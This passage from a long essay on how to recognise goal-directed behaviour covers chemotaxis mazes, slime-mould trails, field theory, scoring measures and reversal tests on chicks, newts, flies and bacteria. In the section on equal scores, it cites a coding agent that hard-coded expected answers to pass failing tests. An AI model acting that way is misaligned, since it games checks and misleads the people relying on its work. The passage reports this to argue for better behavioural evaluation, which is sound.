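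When one branch of a junction leads to a large reservoir and the other is a dead end, the reservoir keeps supplying attractant, while the dead end gradually empties as its attractant diffuses towards the cells, which destroy it. If the dead end is short, it may be almost empty before the first cell reaches the junction, so the slope there points only towards the reservoir. In simulations by Tweedy and colleagues, fewer than 10 per cent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 µm. The share rose with length and levelled off at about 40 per cent beyond 600 µm, not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

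Length matters so much because the clearing time grows with its square. A dead end twice as long holds twice as much attractant, and the slope that drains it is half as steep, so it takes four times as long to empty. If the cells keep the concentration near zero at the open end, the attractant that remains soon takes the form

c = c₁ sin(πx/2L) e^(−t/τ), with τ = 4L²/(π²D)

where x is the distance from the open end and c₁ is a constant. With D at 400 µm² per second, the amount left falls to 37 per cent about every minute in a dead end of 250 µm, and about every six minutes in one of 600 µm. The real process is slower, because the cells are still some way off when the clearing starts.

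The experimenters tested the simulations in silicone rubber mazes with channels 40 µm wide and the same concentration of attractant everywhere at the start. They used mutant *Dictyostelium* that could not make cAMP, so that signals between cells would not confuse the result. Three mazes had the same correct path but different dead ends. Few cells entered short dead ends, but many entered those as long as the correct branch. Cells also went the right way more often at later junctions, where the dead ends had had more time to empty of attractant. When the experimenters replaced cAMP with a similar substance that the enzyme could hardly break down, the cells made almost no progress.

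Mouse pancreatic cancer cells, which break down a different attractant, did about as well as the amoebae, although they took about two days to get through rather than two hours. Their slowness gave them no advantage because their attractant diffuses only about a tenth as fast, probably because much of it is attached to larger proteins. Slower cells should otherwise do better, since they leave more time for dead ends to empty of attractant.

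The title *Seeing around corners* fairly describes the result, although a cell detects only the difference between its own front and rear. By the time the cell reaches the junction, the layout of the channels ahead has already affected that difference.

### Mirages

If cells respond only to the local attractant gradient, some arrangements of channels should lead them the wrong way. Tweedy and colleagues built mazes to do this. In each maze, a path of about 800 µm led from the cells' starting well to a large reservoir of attractant. A T-junction partway along opened onto a dead end with a much smaller well of attractant. They made 16 versions by setting the distance from the start to the junction and the length of the dead end independently to 150, 300, 450 or 600 µm.

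| Start to junction | Junction to small well | Junction to reservoir | What the cells did in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 µm | 150 µm | 650 µm | mostly entered the dead end |
| 450 µm | 150 µm | 350 µm | many entered the dead end, then some turned back |
| 600 µm | 600 µm | 200 µm | mostly headed for the reservoir, but fewer cells entered the maze |

The cells were following the flow of attractant, which depends on distance as well as on the size of the supply. If both wells have the same concentration and the cells keep the junction clear, the steady flow down each channel is inversely proportional to its length. In the first maze, the flow from the small well would be about four times that from the reservoir. In the third, the flow from the reservoir would be three times that from the small well. The reservoir contains far more attractant in every version, but this does not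 affect the flow at the junction. Tweedy and colleagues call the false lead a chemotactic mirage. Across all 16 versions, the model correctly predicted the general pattern, in which a short approach and a short dead end favoured the trap.

Longer dead ends misled more cells in the ordinary mazes, but here shorter ones did. An ordinary dead end misleads cells only until it empties, and longer ones take longer to empty. A dead end with its own supply keeps misleading cells, and the effect is stronger the closer the supply is.

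A dead end without a well can also create a mirage if it branches or widens near the junction, because several channels then feed attractant into the junction at once. The experimenters used this effect to design two pairs of mazes, each with an "easy" and a "hard" version. In one pair, both versions had the same amount of dead-end space, but the hard one had fewer, longer and more branched dead ends. Far fewer cells got through the hard version, although the easy one looks harder to humans.

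In the second maze, some cells went the wrong way and then turned back, which would impress an observer looking for goal pursuit. Tweedy and colleagues explain this by the short dead end, which let attractant from the reservoir reach the misdirected cells. So the cells were following the attractant's slope both when they entered the dead end and when they left it. The first mirage maze shows that the cells do not seek the largest supply of attractant, though an observer who had seen only the ordinary mazes might conclude that they do.

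### The slime mould's trail

These detours work only if the walls that stop the climber also stop the substance. The dead end closed by a mesh, which held bacteria for hours, did not meet that condition. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) deliberately broke the condition in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*. They put *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is one large cell with many nuclei and no brain, on a dish of agar jelly with a well of glucose on the far side, and laid a U-shaped strip of plastic between them. The glucose diffused freely through the agar under the plastic, so the gradient led straight into the U, but the slime mould would not cross the plastic's dry surface.

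*Physarum* leaves a layer of slime wherever it has been. Reid and colleagues first showed that it avoids this slime. They gave 40 slime moulds a choice between a clean arm and a slime-coated arm in a Y-shaped maze, and 39 took the clean arm. When both arms were coated, the slime moulds showed no preference and carried on to the food.

Next, the experimenters ran the U-shaped trap on clean agar and on agar that other slime moulds had already coated with slime, where a new trail would not stand out. On clean agar, 23 of 24 (96 per cent) reached the glucose within five days, compared with 8 of 24 (33 per cent) on coated agar. The slime moulds on coated agar also spent longer in the trap, and almost ten times as long going over ground they had already crossed.

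The experimenters removed the trap to check whether the coating had hidden the glucose or slowed the slime moulds down, rather than hiding their trails. Without the trap, 12 of 13 reached the glucose on clean agar and 15 of 16 on coated agar, with no clear difference in speed or distance travelled. The groups were small, so the coating could have had a slight effect, but that would not explain 16 failures out of 24 in the trap. The trail therefore seems to have made the difference, though eight slime moulds got out without being able to use it.

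Reid and colleagues call the trail an external memory and compare it to the scent trails of ants. Pledge's robot stores its count of turns internally, but the slime mould's record is on the ground, so it only needs to detect whether there is slime where it is now. A fixed rule, "move towards glucose, but avoid slime if there is anywhere else to go", would account for the result. The rule gets the slime mould out of the trap because slime builds up there and makes the trap steadily less attractive.

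### McShea's directing fields

If the surroundings do so much to guide a system around obstacles, they may be what makes it goal-directed. The biologist Daniel McShea has developed this idea, known as field theory, since *Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012). *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) summarises the theory and proposes ways to measure persistence and plasticity. In this theory, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger directing field, external conditions that steer it back when it strays and lead it to the goal from many starting points. The field is the chemical gradient for a bacterium, and the shape of the wall for someone feeling along it for a light switch in the dark. The wall would therefore also be a directing field for a wall-following robot.

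*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of a sea turtle that finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field, which is there to guide it wherever it drifts. Another example is a dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line by orienting to the Milky Way. When experimenters blocked the beetles' view of the sky with shields on their heads, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea accept that the mechanisms inside an animal are critical, but hold that "it is always and only the field that directs". The theory also removes the old puzzle of how a future goal could affect the present, since the field already exists in the space around the animal.

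On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees and does not require a mind, or even life. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which Nagel wanted to exclude, is minimally goal-directed. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that persistence and plasticity arise when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by the field, which describes a tumbling bacterium well. The oil droplet presumably also qualifies.

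Garcia-Valdecasas argues in *Living systems are targeted* (2025) that the theory counts too many physical processes as purposeful. He distinguishes processes that run down towards equilibrium from those that use the same tendencies to stay away from it, as living things do. He adds that living things generate their own sources of guidance. Babcock and McShea had already replied to the general objection that the theory is too broad, saying that their concept of a field is no broader than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers of science readily use.

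The point about guidance is harder to answer, because field theory moves the explanation from the agent to its environment, and in some of these cases the agent made the relevant part of the environment. In the mazes of Tweedy and colleagues, there was no gradient until the cells destroyed some of the attractant. McShea could correctly reply that the gradient is still external to each cell, and that the same cells with the same enzyme ended up in different places when only the channels changed. Making their own gradients isn't evidence that the cells have a target, since those gradients led them into the mirages.

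The claim that only the field directs is too strong, however. A lamp in a dark room attracts a moth and repels a slime mould. The light is the same for both, so the difference in where they end up has to come from the organisms. Babcock and McShea do say that a field is not sufficient for goal-directedness, which allows for a bacterium without working receptors that wanders at random in a gradient. But that doesn't explain why the moth and the slime mould, which both respond to the light, move in opposite directions.

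A Bug robot is an even harder case. Suppose it finds its position from satellite signals, which Babcock and McShea count as a field. If someone types in new target coordinates, the robot goes somewhere else, although the signals and the walls have not changed. Babcock and McShea also list wants and intentions as possible fields, so they might count the stored coordinates as a field inside the robot. The theory would then cover the robot, but the field that changed its destination would not be part of its surroundings.

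## What outcome patterns alone can establish

An observer who cannot see a robot's stored coordinates or a bacterium's methyl groups can still record which outcomes the system reaches, where it starts from, and what happens when something interferes. Several mid-century philosophers thought such records were enough to identify goal-directedness. In the definition that Tugby draws from their work, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if it is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome. The system's origin is irrelevant, so a machine that came together by accident could meet the definition, and a weapon could be directed at innocent people whatever its designer intended.

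### The marble, the heater, the cell and the robot

The marble in its bowl, the room with the constant heater and a population of *E. coli* in a channel all meet this definition. The right-hand robot in the building with the partition meets it only if the observer stops watching when the robot reaches the door, before it walks back in. Until then, the robot's path leads out by the door even if someone moves it to another tile on the way.

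Nagel excluded the marble with a condition on the system's internal parts. As Lee and McShea summarise it, a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to one another's changes, so that when a disturbance alters some of them, others change in a way that corrects for it. If a ship turns, its sound reaches a homing torpedo from a new angle, and the torpedo's parts together move the rudder until the torpedo is back on course. The parts must also be able to vary separately, which is the orthogonality condition. The torpedo meets it because the laws of physics don't tie the rudder to the sound, and a mechanic could disconnect them.

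This excludes the marble, because its position on the slope determines the pull towards the bottom. It also excludes the constant heater, which gives the same power throughout. More heat leaks out as the room warms, but the temperatures inside and outside the room directly determine the leak.

The bacterium and the robot both meet Nagel's condition. Biologists have changed the amount of one chemotaxis enzyme while leaving the other parts of the cell alone, and the robot's touch sensor is separate from its wheels. But their parts do not compensate for departures from the outcome the observer had in mind. The robot's wheels bring it back when it drifts away from a wall, but nothing in it responds to its distance from the door. In *E. coli*, methylation returns the kinase to its usual activity, and the cell climbs the gradient only because that return is slow. Meeting Nagel's condition is good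 evidence that a system regulates something, but that may not be the outcome the observer had in mind.

The self-regulating heater is harder to classify. Its power rises in cold weather, which offsets part of the extra heat loss, and an engineer could replace the ceramic without changing the walls, so it seems to meet Nagel's condition. In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr made a different distinction, calling behaviour "teleonomic" if an internal program controls it and "teleomatic" if it follows from natural laws alone. The ceramic has no program, so Mayr would presumably have called its behaviour teleomatic, like the marble's. The box with the memory chip, which gives the same power in every room and all weather, would presumably count as teleonomic. Mayr's distinction may be the right one, but an observer could not apply it just by watching the room.

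### Scoring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition on hold and tried to measure the two properties. Persistence, in their version, is how much more often a system moves towards its goal than chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move from the same place would be towards the goal. On an open line, R is 0.5. On a grid, it is 0.33 at an edge point where only one of the three possible moves leads closer. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. Where every possible move leads closer, as in the corner of a grid, R is 1 and the score is undefined.

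Plasticity depends on how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves further away:

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of the line that best fits path length against starting distance. If the system goes straight to the goal, each extra metre of distance adds a metre to the path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra metre of distance adds two metres to the path, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

They first applied the formulas to films of *E. coli* in a steady gradient of methylaspartate. They recorded each cell's position along the channel every half-second, counted a move up the gradient as good, and calculated persistence separately for eleven bands of the channel. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3 per cent, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most bands had a persistence of about 0.04. This is roughly what the simple model of runs predicts, since a cell with upward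 runs of 1.05 seconds and downward runs of 0.95 spends 52.5 per cent of its swimming time going up. The bands at the two ends had values of about 0 and 0.16, probably because many tracks there left the camera's view too soon to count.

A channel with open ends has no natural endpoint, so to measure plasticity Lee and McShea drew an imaginary line across it and treated that line as the goal. The slope was 1.401 for one line and 1.994 for another closer to the source, which gives plasticities of 0.714 and 0.502.

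In a second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9-inch grid. He started at the centre with one finger on the plate and moved from point to point along the grid lines until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time. His persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to twelve steps, and his plasticity was 0.176. On average he could feel the heat only within about four steps of the source, and he was more persistent there. Further out, his persistence was still above zero on average, although he had no heat to guide him. He could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn away from them towards places he had not tried. A score above chance therefore does not show that a signal from the goal was steering the system.

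The person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent and that goal-directedness comes in degrees. They warn against ranking the person against the bacteria, because the two set-ups had almost nothing in common. They also warn that the scores cannot identify a goal-directed system. They propose no cut-off, and using the formulas requires already knowing where the goal is.

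The heated room supports the second warning. Lee and McShea allow the "space" to be a range of temperatures, and there the constant heater, which has no thermometer, scores higher than the on-off thermostat, which has both a thermometer and a reference. With the constant heater, the temperature always moves towards 20 °C, so P and Q are both 1. The thermostat keeps its room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, but within that band the temperature moves towards 20 °C about half the time and away from it the other half, so its persistence is about 0.

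Detours also lower the persistence score, because every step away from the goal counts as a bad move. In the U-shaped trap, with R at 0.5 and all moves the same length, three robots from the earlier examples score as follows.

| Robot | Distance travelled | Part of it towards the goal | Persistence | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reduces its distance | 3 m | 3 m | 1 | no |
| Bug2 | 9.5 m | 6.75 m | 0.42 | yes |
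| Bug1 | 20.5 m | 12.25 m | 0.20 | yes |

Lee and McShea would adjust R beside the walls, which would change the figures for the two Bug robots, but leaving the trap would still count against them. Plasticity does not correct this, because it is calculated only from paths that arrive, and the stuck robot has none. Excluding failed paths may also have made the bacteria look better than they were. Cells that wandered out of view before reaching the line were not measured, and cells with short paths were the most likely to be included. Lee and McShea acknowledge this but doubt that it biased the slope.

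### Missing goals and too many goals

Someone has to name the goal before any of these scores can be calculated. The philosopher Israel Scheffler thought that the definitions of his day failed at this point. One of his objections was that a goal may not exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but no signal from either can have corrected their course. This is a serious problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, whose feedback depends on signals from the goal. It is less serious for a robot that steers by stored coordinates, because the robot will go to the spot whether or not anything is there.

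Scheffler's other objection concerns a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also many other goals. A theory that assigns goals from past successes gives no way to choose among them, and no basis for assigning any goal to a system that never succeeds. For example, a machine that always overshoots its target may have a goal, but its record contains no outcome that it reliably reaches.

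Tugby argues that defining a system's goal by what the system would do runs into the same trouble as defining a disposition, such as fragility, by what would happen if someone struck the object. On this definition, a cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch any mouse that appeared. But suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would drop the hunt, so the definition implies that it was not after a mouse, even though it was waiting for one.

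A philosopher could add that the cat's psychology must stay the same throughout, but the test would still give wrong results in other cases. Odd shadows might make a hawk miss its prey without changing anything in the hawk. Another hawk might only ever wound its prey, which would make wounding look like its goal. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the test wrongly counts cream as a goal of its crouching.

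Adding a condition that excludes obstacles would not fix the definition. Nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and any mouse.

Tugby does not claim to have proved that no version could work. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, a "power" directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever happens. Some philosophers have suggested instead that an internal representation fixes the goal, but he finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have one. A power would determine the cat's goal, but it would not give an observer any new way to discover that goal.

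These objections weaken a definition more than an experiment, because an experimenter can state which obstacles she used. "The room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C when it is −5 °C outside and the heater gives 4,000 W" is a testable claim, and the bowl of salmon example does not refute it. The problem of too many possible goals still applies to experiments, because an experiment can rule out only the candidates that someone thought to separate. When biologists replaced aspartate with methylaspartate, they ruled out food as the goal, but not the attractant itself, contact with the receptor, or low kinase activity.

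### Agent or device

Researchers who study artificial agents have recast the question as one about prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. They describe a system in two ways. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is something that usually picks the best action for some goal. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be if it were an agent, averaged over all the goals on a list (M_g), and how probable it would be if it were a device, averaged over all the rules on a list (M_d). If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

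P(agent) = M_g/(M_g + M_d)

For example, a robot on an open floor can move in four directions, and each of four balloons is equally likely to be its goal. It has just moved right, and it now moves right ten more times, reaching the tile next to the red balloon.

For the agent description, Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of ten best moves in a row is then 1/11. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, and the other three fit so badly that they add almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44, or 0.0227. For the device description, a rule sets each move according to the tile ahead and the last move. The tile ahead was always empty and the last move was always to the right. If every way of dividing the probability among the four moves is equally likely beforehand, ten identical choices have a probability of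 6/(11 × 12 × 13), so M_d is 0.0035. These values give an 87 per cent probability that the robot is an agent.

However, the rule "if the way is clear, keep going" produces the same ten moves. The agent description comes out more probable because the observer spread the probability over few goals and many rules. With 100 possible goals, of which only the red balloon fits, M_g falls to 0.0009 and the probability of an agent to 21 per cent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such choices, and call it a subjective probability.

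They tested the method on a simulated grid with four balloons. It classified a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. It classified a system that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. They remark that an observer might be tempted to say the wall follower wants to avoid walls, but that a simple reactive rule removes the temptation. The list of possible goals included the four balloons and nothing about walls, which partly determined the result.

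The measure compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, one as a device following a rule and one as an agent pursuing a goal, and favours the simpler one. A thermostat is borderline, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, falls clearly on the agent side, even when it plays without searching ahead. Its description as a device is a huge list of numbers, while "its goal is to win" is short. A fixed rule can therefore count as an agent on this measure if the rule is complicated and the goal is simple, but a high score does not show that the system contains a goal.

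### How finely to describe a goal

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it in terms of a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. How goal-directed a decision is towards that function depends on how well we can predict the decision by assuming that it optimises the function. The score is lowest for random choices and highest when the system always takes the one best action. Under this measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect.

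That last rule should exclude the constant heater, which can do only one thing. The on-off thermostat should score well for "stay close to 20 °C" but badly for "stay above freezing", because turning the heater on or off in a room at 20 °C makes no immediate difference to the second goal. So the measure can sometimes distinguish between goals that the same end state would satisfy.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that outcome patterns alone can't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none, no route is better than any other, and its search is indistinguishable from aimless wandering. Scheffler's example of searching for the Holy Grail raises the same problem. As a partial remedy, Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2025 estimating an agent's capabilities in separate tests and then comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities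 allow.

Another of their objections applies to every measure in which an observer supplies the goal, because the behaviour seen so far may fit more than one goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Behaviour that fits a goal described by a list of conditions may also fit the same goal with one more condition. For example, if the outside temperature never fell below −30 °C last winter, a thermostat that held 20 °C throughout fits both "hold 20 °C" and "hold 20 °C unless it is below −30 °C outside". An experimenter can test that exception by cooling the air outside, but other untested exceptions will always remain.

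They doubt that looking inside a system would help. The same goal may correspond to quite different internal arrangements, and part of it may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that is after cheese only ever looks for something yellow. To illustrate the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows only that one way of reading one kind of network failed. It doesn't apply to a thermostat, where someone can turn the dial and see whether the room temperature follows.

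Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The robot and balloons example supports this conclusion for scores of this kind, since the same ten moves scored 87 per cent with one list of goals and 21 per cent with another. Observers who agree on the list will get the same score, so the score depends on the list but is not arbitrary.

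### Equal scores from different policies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that AI agents need behavioural tests. They use "equifinality" in another sense, to mean that different policies earn the same score. Their opening example is two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Another is two coding agents whose repairs pass every test, although one found the underlying fault and the other hard-coded the expected answers for the cases that failed.

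Let M be the score a policy earns, and let φ be a property someone cares about, such as robustness or strategy. If two policies have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds another measurement of what the agents do, B, which differs whenever φ differs.

Raffin and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple oscillators, which move a simulated walking robot's joints in a set rhythm and ignore its sensors, could compete with learned policies on the usual benchmarks. When noise was added to the sensors, the learned policies performed much worse, while the oscillators performed as before. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore not even evidence that a controller uses feedback.

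The maze robots fit the same scheme. The right-hand rule, Pledge's rule and the Bug algorithms all score the same if M is whether the robot gets out of the building with the partition. Moving the door serves as B, because the Bug robots then go round to where the door used to be and the wall followers do not. But B has to come from behaviour, so no test of this kind can tell the ceramic heater from the box with the memory chip. Cherep and colleagues regard the study of internal mechanisms as complementary to their tests, but for the two heaters it is the only method that would work.

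### Goals without representations

Many biologists and philosophers would reply that none of this counts against bacteria having goals, because having a goal doesn't require representing it. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* calls a family of such views the teleological approach and regards it as dominant. Denis Walsh, for instance, defines agency as "the capacity to pursue a goal-state and sustain that state despite perturbations", which doesn't mention an inner representation of the goal. Fermín Fulda also holds that organisms sometimes have to be understood as agents. On a view of this kind, *E. coli* really does pursue the rich end of the channel, by running and tumbling.

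There are good reasons to attribute goals on the basis of outcome patterns alone. Mutants without working CheA swim just as actively as normal cells but split evenly between the branches at every junction, so "the normal cells go for the attractant" describes a real difference and predicts what they will do in a new maze. Requiring representations would also exclude most living things, and might even exclude some of what mammals do. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work on mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, and they take it to show that the mice need not represent the goal itself to reach it.

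*The Deliberation Model* accepts that such behaviour is goal-directed but denies that this makes the organism an agent. It points out that any system with an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from all nearby states, shows persistence and plasticity. It then writes an organism's behaviour as a function of its sensory inputs, B = f(Γ). If natural selection shaped f, it has in effect fixed the organism's responses in advance, and the organism no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. On this account, an organism is an agent only when it has to weigh several goals and its inherited rule doesn't settle the choice.

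Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also reject outward behaviour as a criterion, and classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have a memory but use it in a fixed way. Class III systems change how they process information through their own activity, which the paper proposes as a necessary condition for agency. Every fixed feedback rule would fail this condition, however well it handled detours. The classes are not easy to apply, though. They place the ordinary on-off thermostat in Class I and the "Bang Bang" thermostat, normally another name for the same device, in Class II.

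Neither objection refutes the claim that bacteria have goals, because both concern the stronger notion of agency. The harder question for the teleological approach is which goal a bacterium has. If the pattern of outcomes fixes the goal, then the goal of a cell swimming toward methylaspartate is a chemical it cannot use. Defenders of the approach can answer that chemotaxis evolved because it usually led to food, so food is the goal and methylaspartate a decoy. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on evidence about the history of the species, which tests of a swimming cell cannot provide.

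## Tests that reverse the effect of an action

In all the tests so far, the system's actions kept their usual effects. The heater warmed the room, and a step forward brought the robot closer to whatever was in front of it. A reversal test inverts one of these effects, so the system's usual action now moves it away from the end state. An observer can then see whether the system changes its action or keeps repeating the old one.

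A thermostat keeps repeating it. The proportional thermostat from the earlier example heats the room with P = 400(23.75 − T) watts, so with 5 °C outside the heat balance is

C dT/dt = 400(23.75 − T) − 100(T − 5) = 500(20 − T)

and the room moves towards 20 °C. Suppose an electrician connects a cooler to the same thermostat. The power now removes heat, so the first term changes sign:

C dT/dt = −400(23.75 − T) − 100(T − 5) = 300(T − 30)

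A room at 20 °C is ten degrees below 30, so it cools, and the difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 6,000 seconds. After about 50 minutes the room is at 13.75 °C and the cooler is removing 4,000 W. If that is the cooler's limit, the room keeps cooling until 4,000 W leaks in through the walls, which happens at −35 °C. Engineers call this positive feedback because the error leads to an action that increases it.

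The rewired room still passes the equifinality test. If it starts at 35 °C, it loses heat through the walls until it falls below 23.75 °C. The cooler then comes on, and the room again ends at −35 °C. As before, the room reaches the same end state from every start, but that state is 55 degrees away from the old one.

An experimenter can also reverse the loop at the sensor. A thermostat with a normal heater and an inverted thermometer has positive feedback too. If a cooler then replaces the heater, the two inversions cancel, and the cooler runs when the room is too warm.

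### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a reversal test on 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, that had learned to eat from a cup in a narrow alley. Photocells tracked each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, and for the 20 controls it moved half as far.

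When a chick steps a distance x towards the cup and the cup moves gx in the same direction, the gap between them changes by (g − 1)x. Normally g is 0 and the gap shrinks by x. For the controls g was 0.5, so the gap shrank by half a step and they only had to walk twice as far as usual. For the others g was 2, so each step towards the cup widened the gap by a whole step. They could reach the cup only by walking away from it, so that it caught up with them.

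For half the chicks in each group, all the visible surroundings moved along with the cup. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days and had one minute to reach the cup in each trial.

| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole surroundings | 94% | 22% |
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |

The chicks with the reversed cup mostly chased it away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger turned the motor off, and all four groups reached the cup in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. So the chicks could walk to food, and a hundred trials with the reversal had not changed how they did it.

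Each chick departed from this pattern when only the cup moved, first getting better and then getting worse. A piece of glitter tape marked the place in the alley where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. Hershberger compares this to a detour, since the chick approaches a landmark before it approaches the food. With practice the chicks began to turn too early, and once they faced the cup they chased it away.

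Chick No. 3 succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, although its whole surroundings moved. It walked sideways with its head up until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the other chicks. According to Hershberger, the reversal affected only what the chick could see, so it could still carry out a memorised pattern of steps as long as it didn't look at the cup. The chick had found a way to avoid using its approach rule, which still had the wrong sign.

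Hershberger was testing a theory by the control theorist William Powers, in which an animal intends a perception, such as the cup looming larger, and a feedback loop moves its legs to produce it. Reversing the sign of the feedback should make such a loop increase its error instead of reducing it, and it did. Hershberger did not conclude that chicks have no goals. Other psychologists take behaviour like this as a sign that the animal does not know what its action leads to. Both readings can be true, because a system can have a fixed reference and be unable to discover that its actions no longer serve it.

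### Newts, flies and bacteria

Earlier experimenters had reversed the feedback loop by operating on the animal. According to Discover's *the brain is made of its own architects*, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated newts' eyes by 180 degrees in the early 1940s, gave the newts two days to recover, and then cut the optic nerve, which in newts grows back within about a month.

Stone repeated and extended the experiment in *Functional Polarization in Retinal Development and Its Reestablishment in Regenerating Retinae*. When a lure appeared, newts with a rotated eye went for it in the opposite direction. Inside a turning striped drum, they turned against the stripes, whereas normal newts turn with them. Newts with only the rotated eye tended to swim in circles. Normal behaviour returned when Stone rotated the eye back.

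He also grafted eyes onto the opposite side of the head, which can reverse either front and back or up and down without affecting the other. The newts then made errors only along the reversed axis. Each part of the retina evidently had a fixed connection to a direction of movement, and failure did not change it. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, people wearing prisms that reverse their vision can learn to guide their movements with it, but amphibians with reversed vision cannot.

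The newts' rule becomes fixed during development. Stone also rotated the eyes of salamander embryos. Those operated on early enough grew up with normal vision, but those operated on after the layers of the retina had begun to form had completely reversed vision. The early embryos corrected the rotation before they could see, so they were presumably responding to the surrounding tissue and not to the results of any movement.

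In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a hoverfly's head by 180 degrees and fixed it there with wax, so that its left and right eyes changed places. The fly turned in the opposite direction to the stripes of a rotating drum, as Stone's newts did, and when it moved of its own accord among stationary stripes, it went round in circles.

A fly's own turns make the stripes slide across its eyes. It was an old puzzle why the reflex that makes the fly follow moving stripes doesn't then turn it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded from the circling that the nervous system uses the command to turn to predict how far the stripes will slide, and corrects only for the difference between the predicted and actual slide. With the head inverted, a turn of 10 degrees makes the stripes slide 10 degrees in the wrong direction. The difference is 20 degrees, and the correction makes the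 fly turn further. If the reflex were switched off during voluntary movement, as another explanation held, twisting the head should not affect the fly's own turns.

On this account the fly predicts the effects of its own actions, which a thermostat does not, but it still fails because the prediction is as fixed as the reflex. Hershberger mentions these flies among earlier cases of runaway behaviour, but he thought such cases less than compelling because they involved reflexes and surgery, so he changed the chicks' surroundings instead of the chicks.

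A small mutation can reverse a bacterium's response to a chemical. Bi, Jin and Sourjik (2018), in *Inverted signaling by bacterial chemotaxis receptors*, lengthened the part of *E. coli*'s aspartate receptor that crosses the cell membrane. Methylaspartate normally lowers the activity of the kinase CheA. It still did so when the receptor had one extra amino acid, but it raised the activity when the receptor had two or three. An active kinase makes the cell tumble, so cells whose only receptors had two extra amino acids tumbled more as they swam up a methylaspartate gradient, and drifted down it. The inverted receptor was about 240 times less sensitive.

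The enzymes that adjust the receptor's methyl groups did not correct the error, since the sign of the response was the same with or without them. This follows from the integral control law, because methylation returns the kinase to its usual activity whether the attractant has pushed it down or up. Methylation responds to the kinase's activity, not to whether the cell is approaching the attractant. *Bacillus subtilis* naturally has the opposite sign at the kinase, but its motors also respond the opposite way. The inversions cancel, as they did in the room with an inverted thermometer and a cooler, so it still swims towards attractants.

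### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

The reversal test is one of a pair that psychologists use on animals. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires requires experimental evidence for both. The action must be sensitive to the link between the action and its outcome, and to the outcome's current value. An action that fails either criterion might be a habit, which a stimulus triggers regardless of the results.

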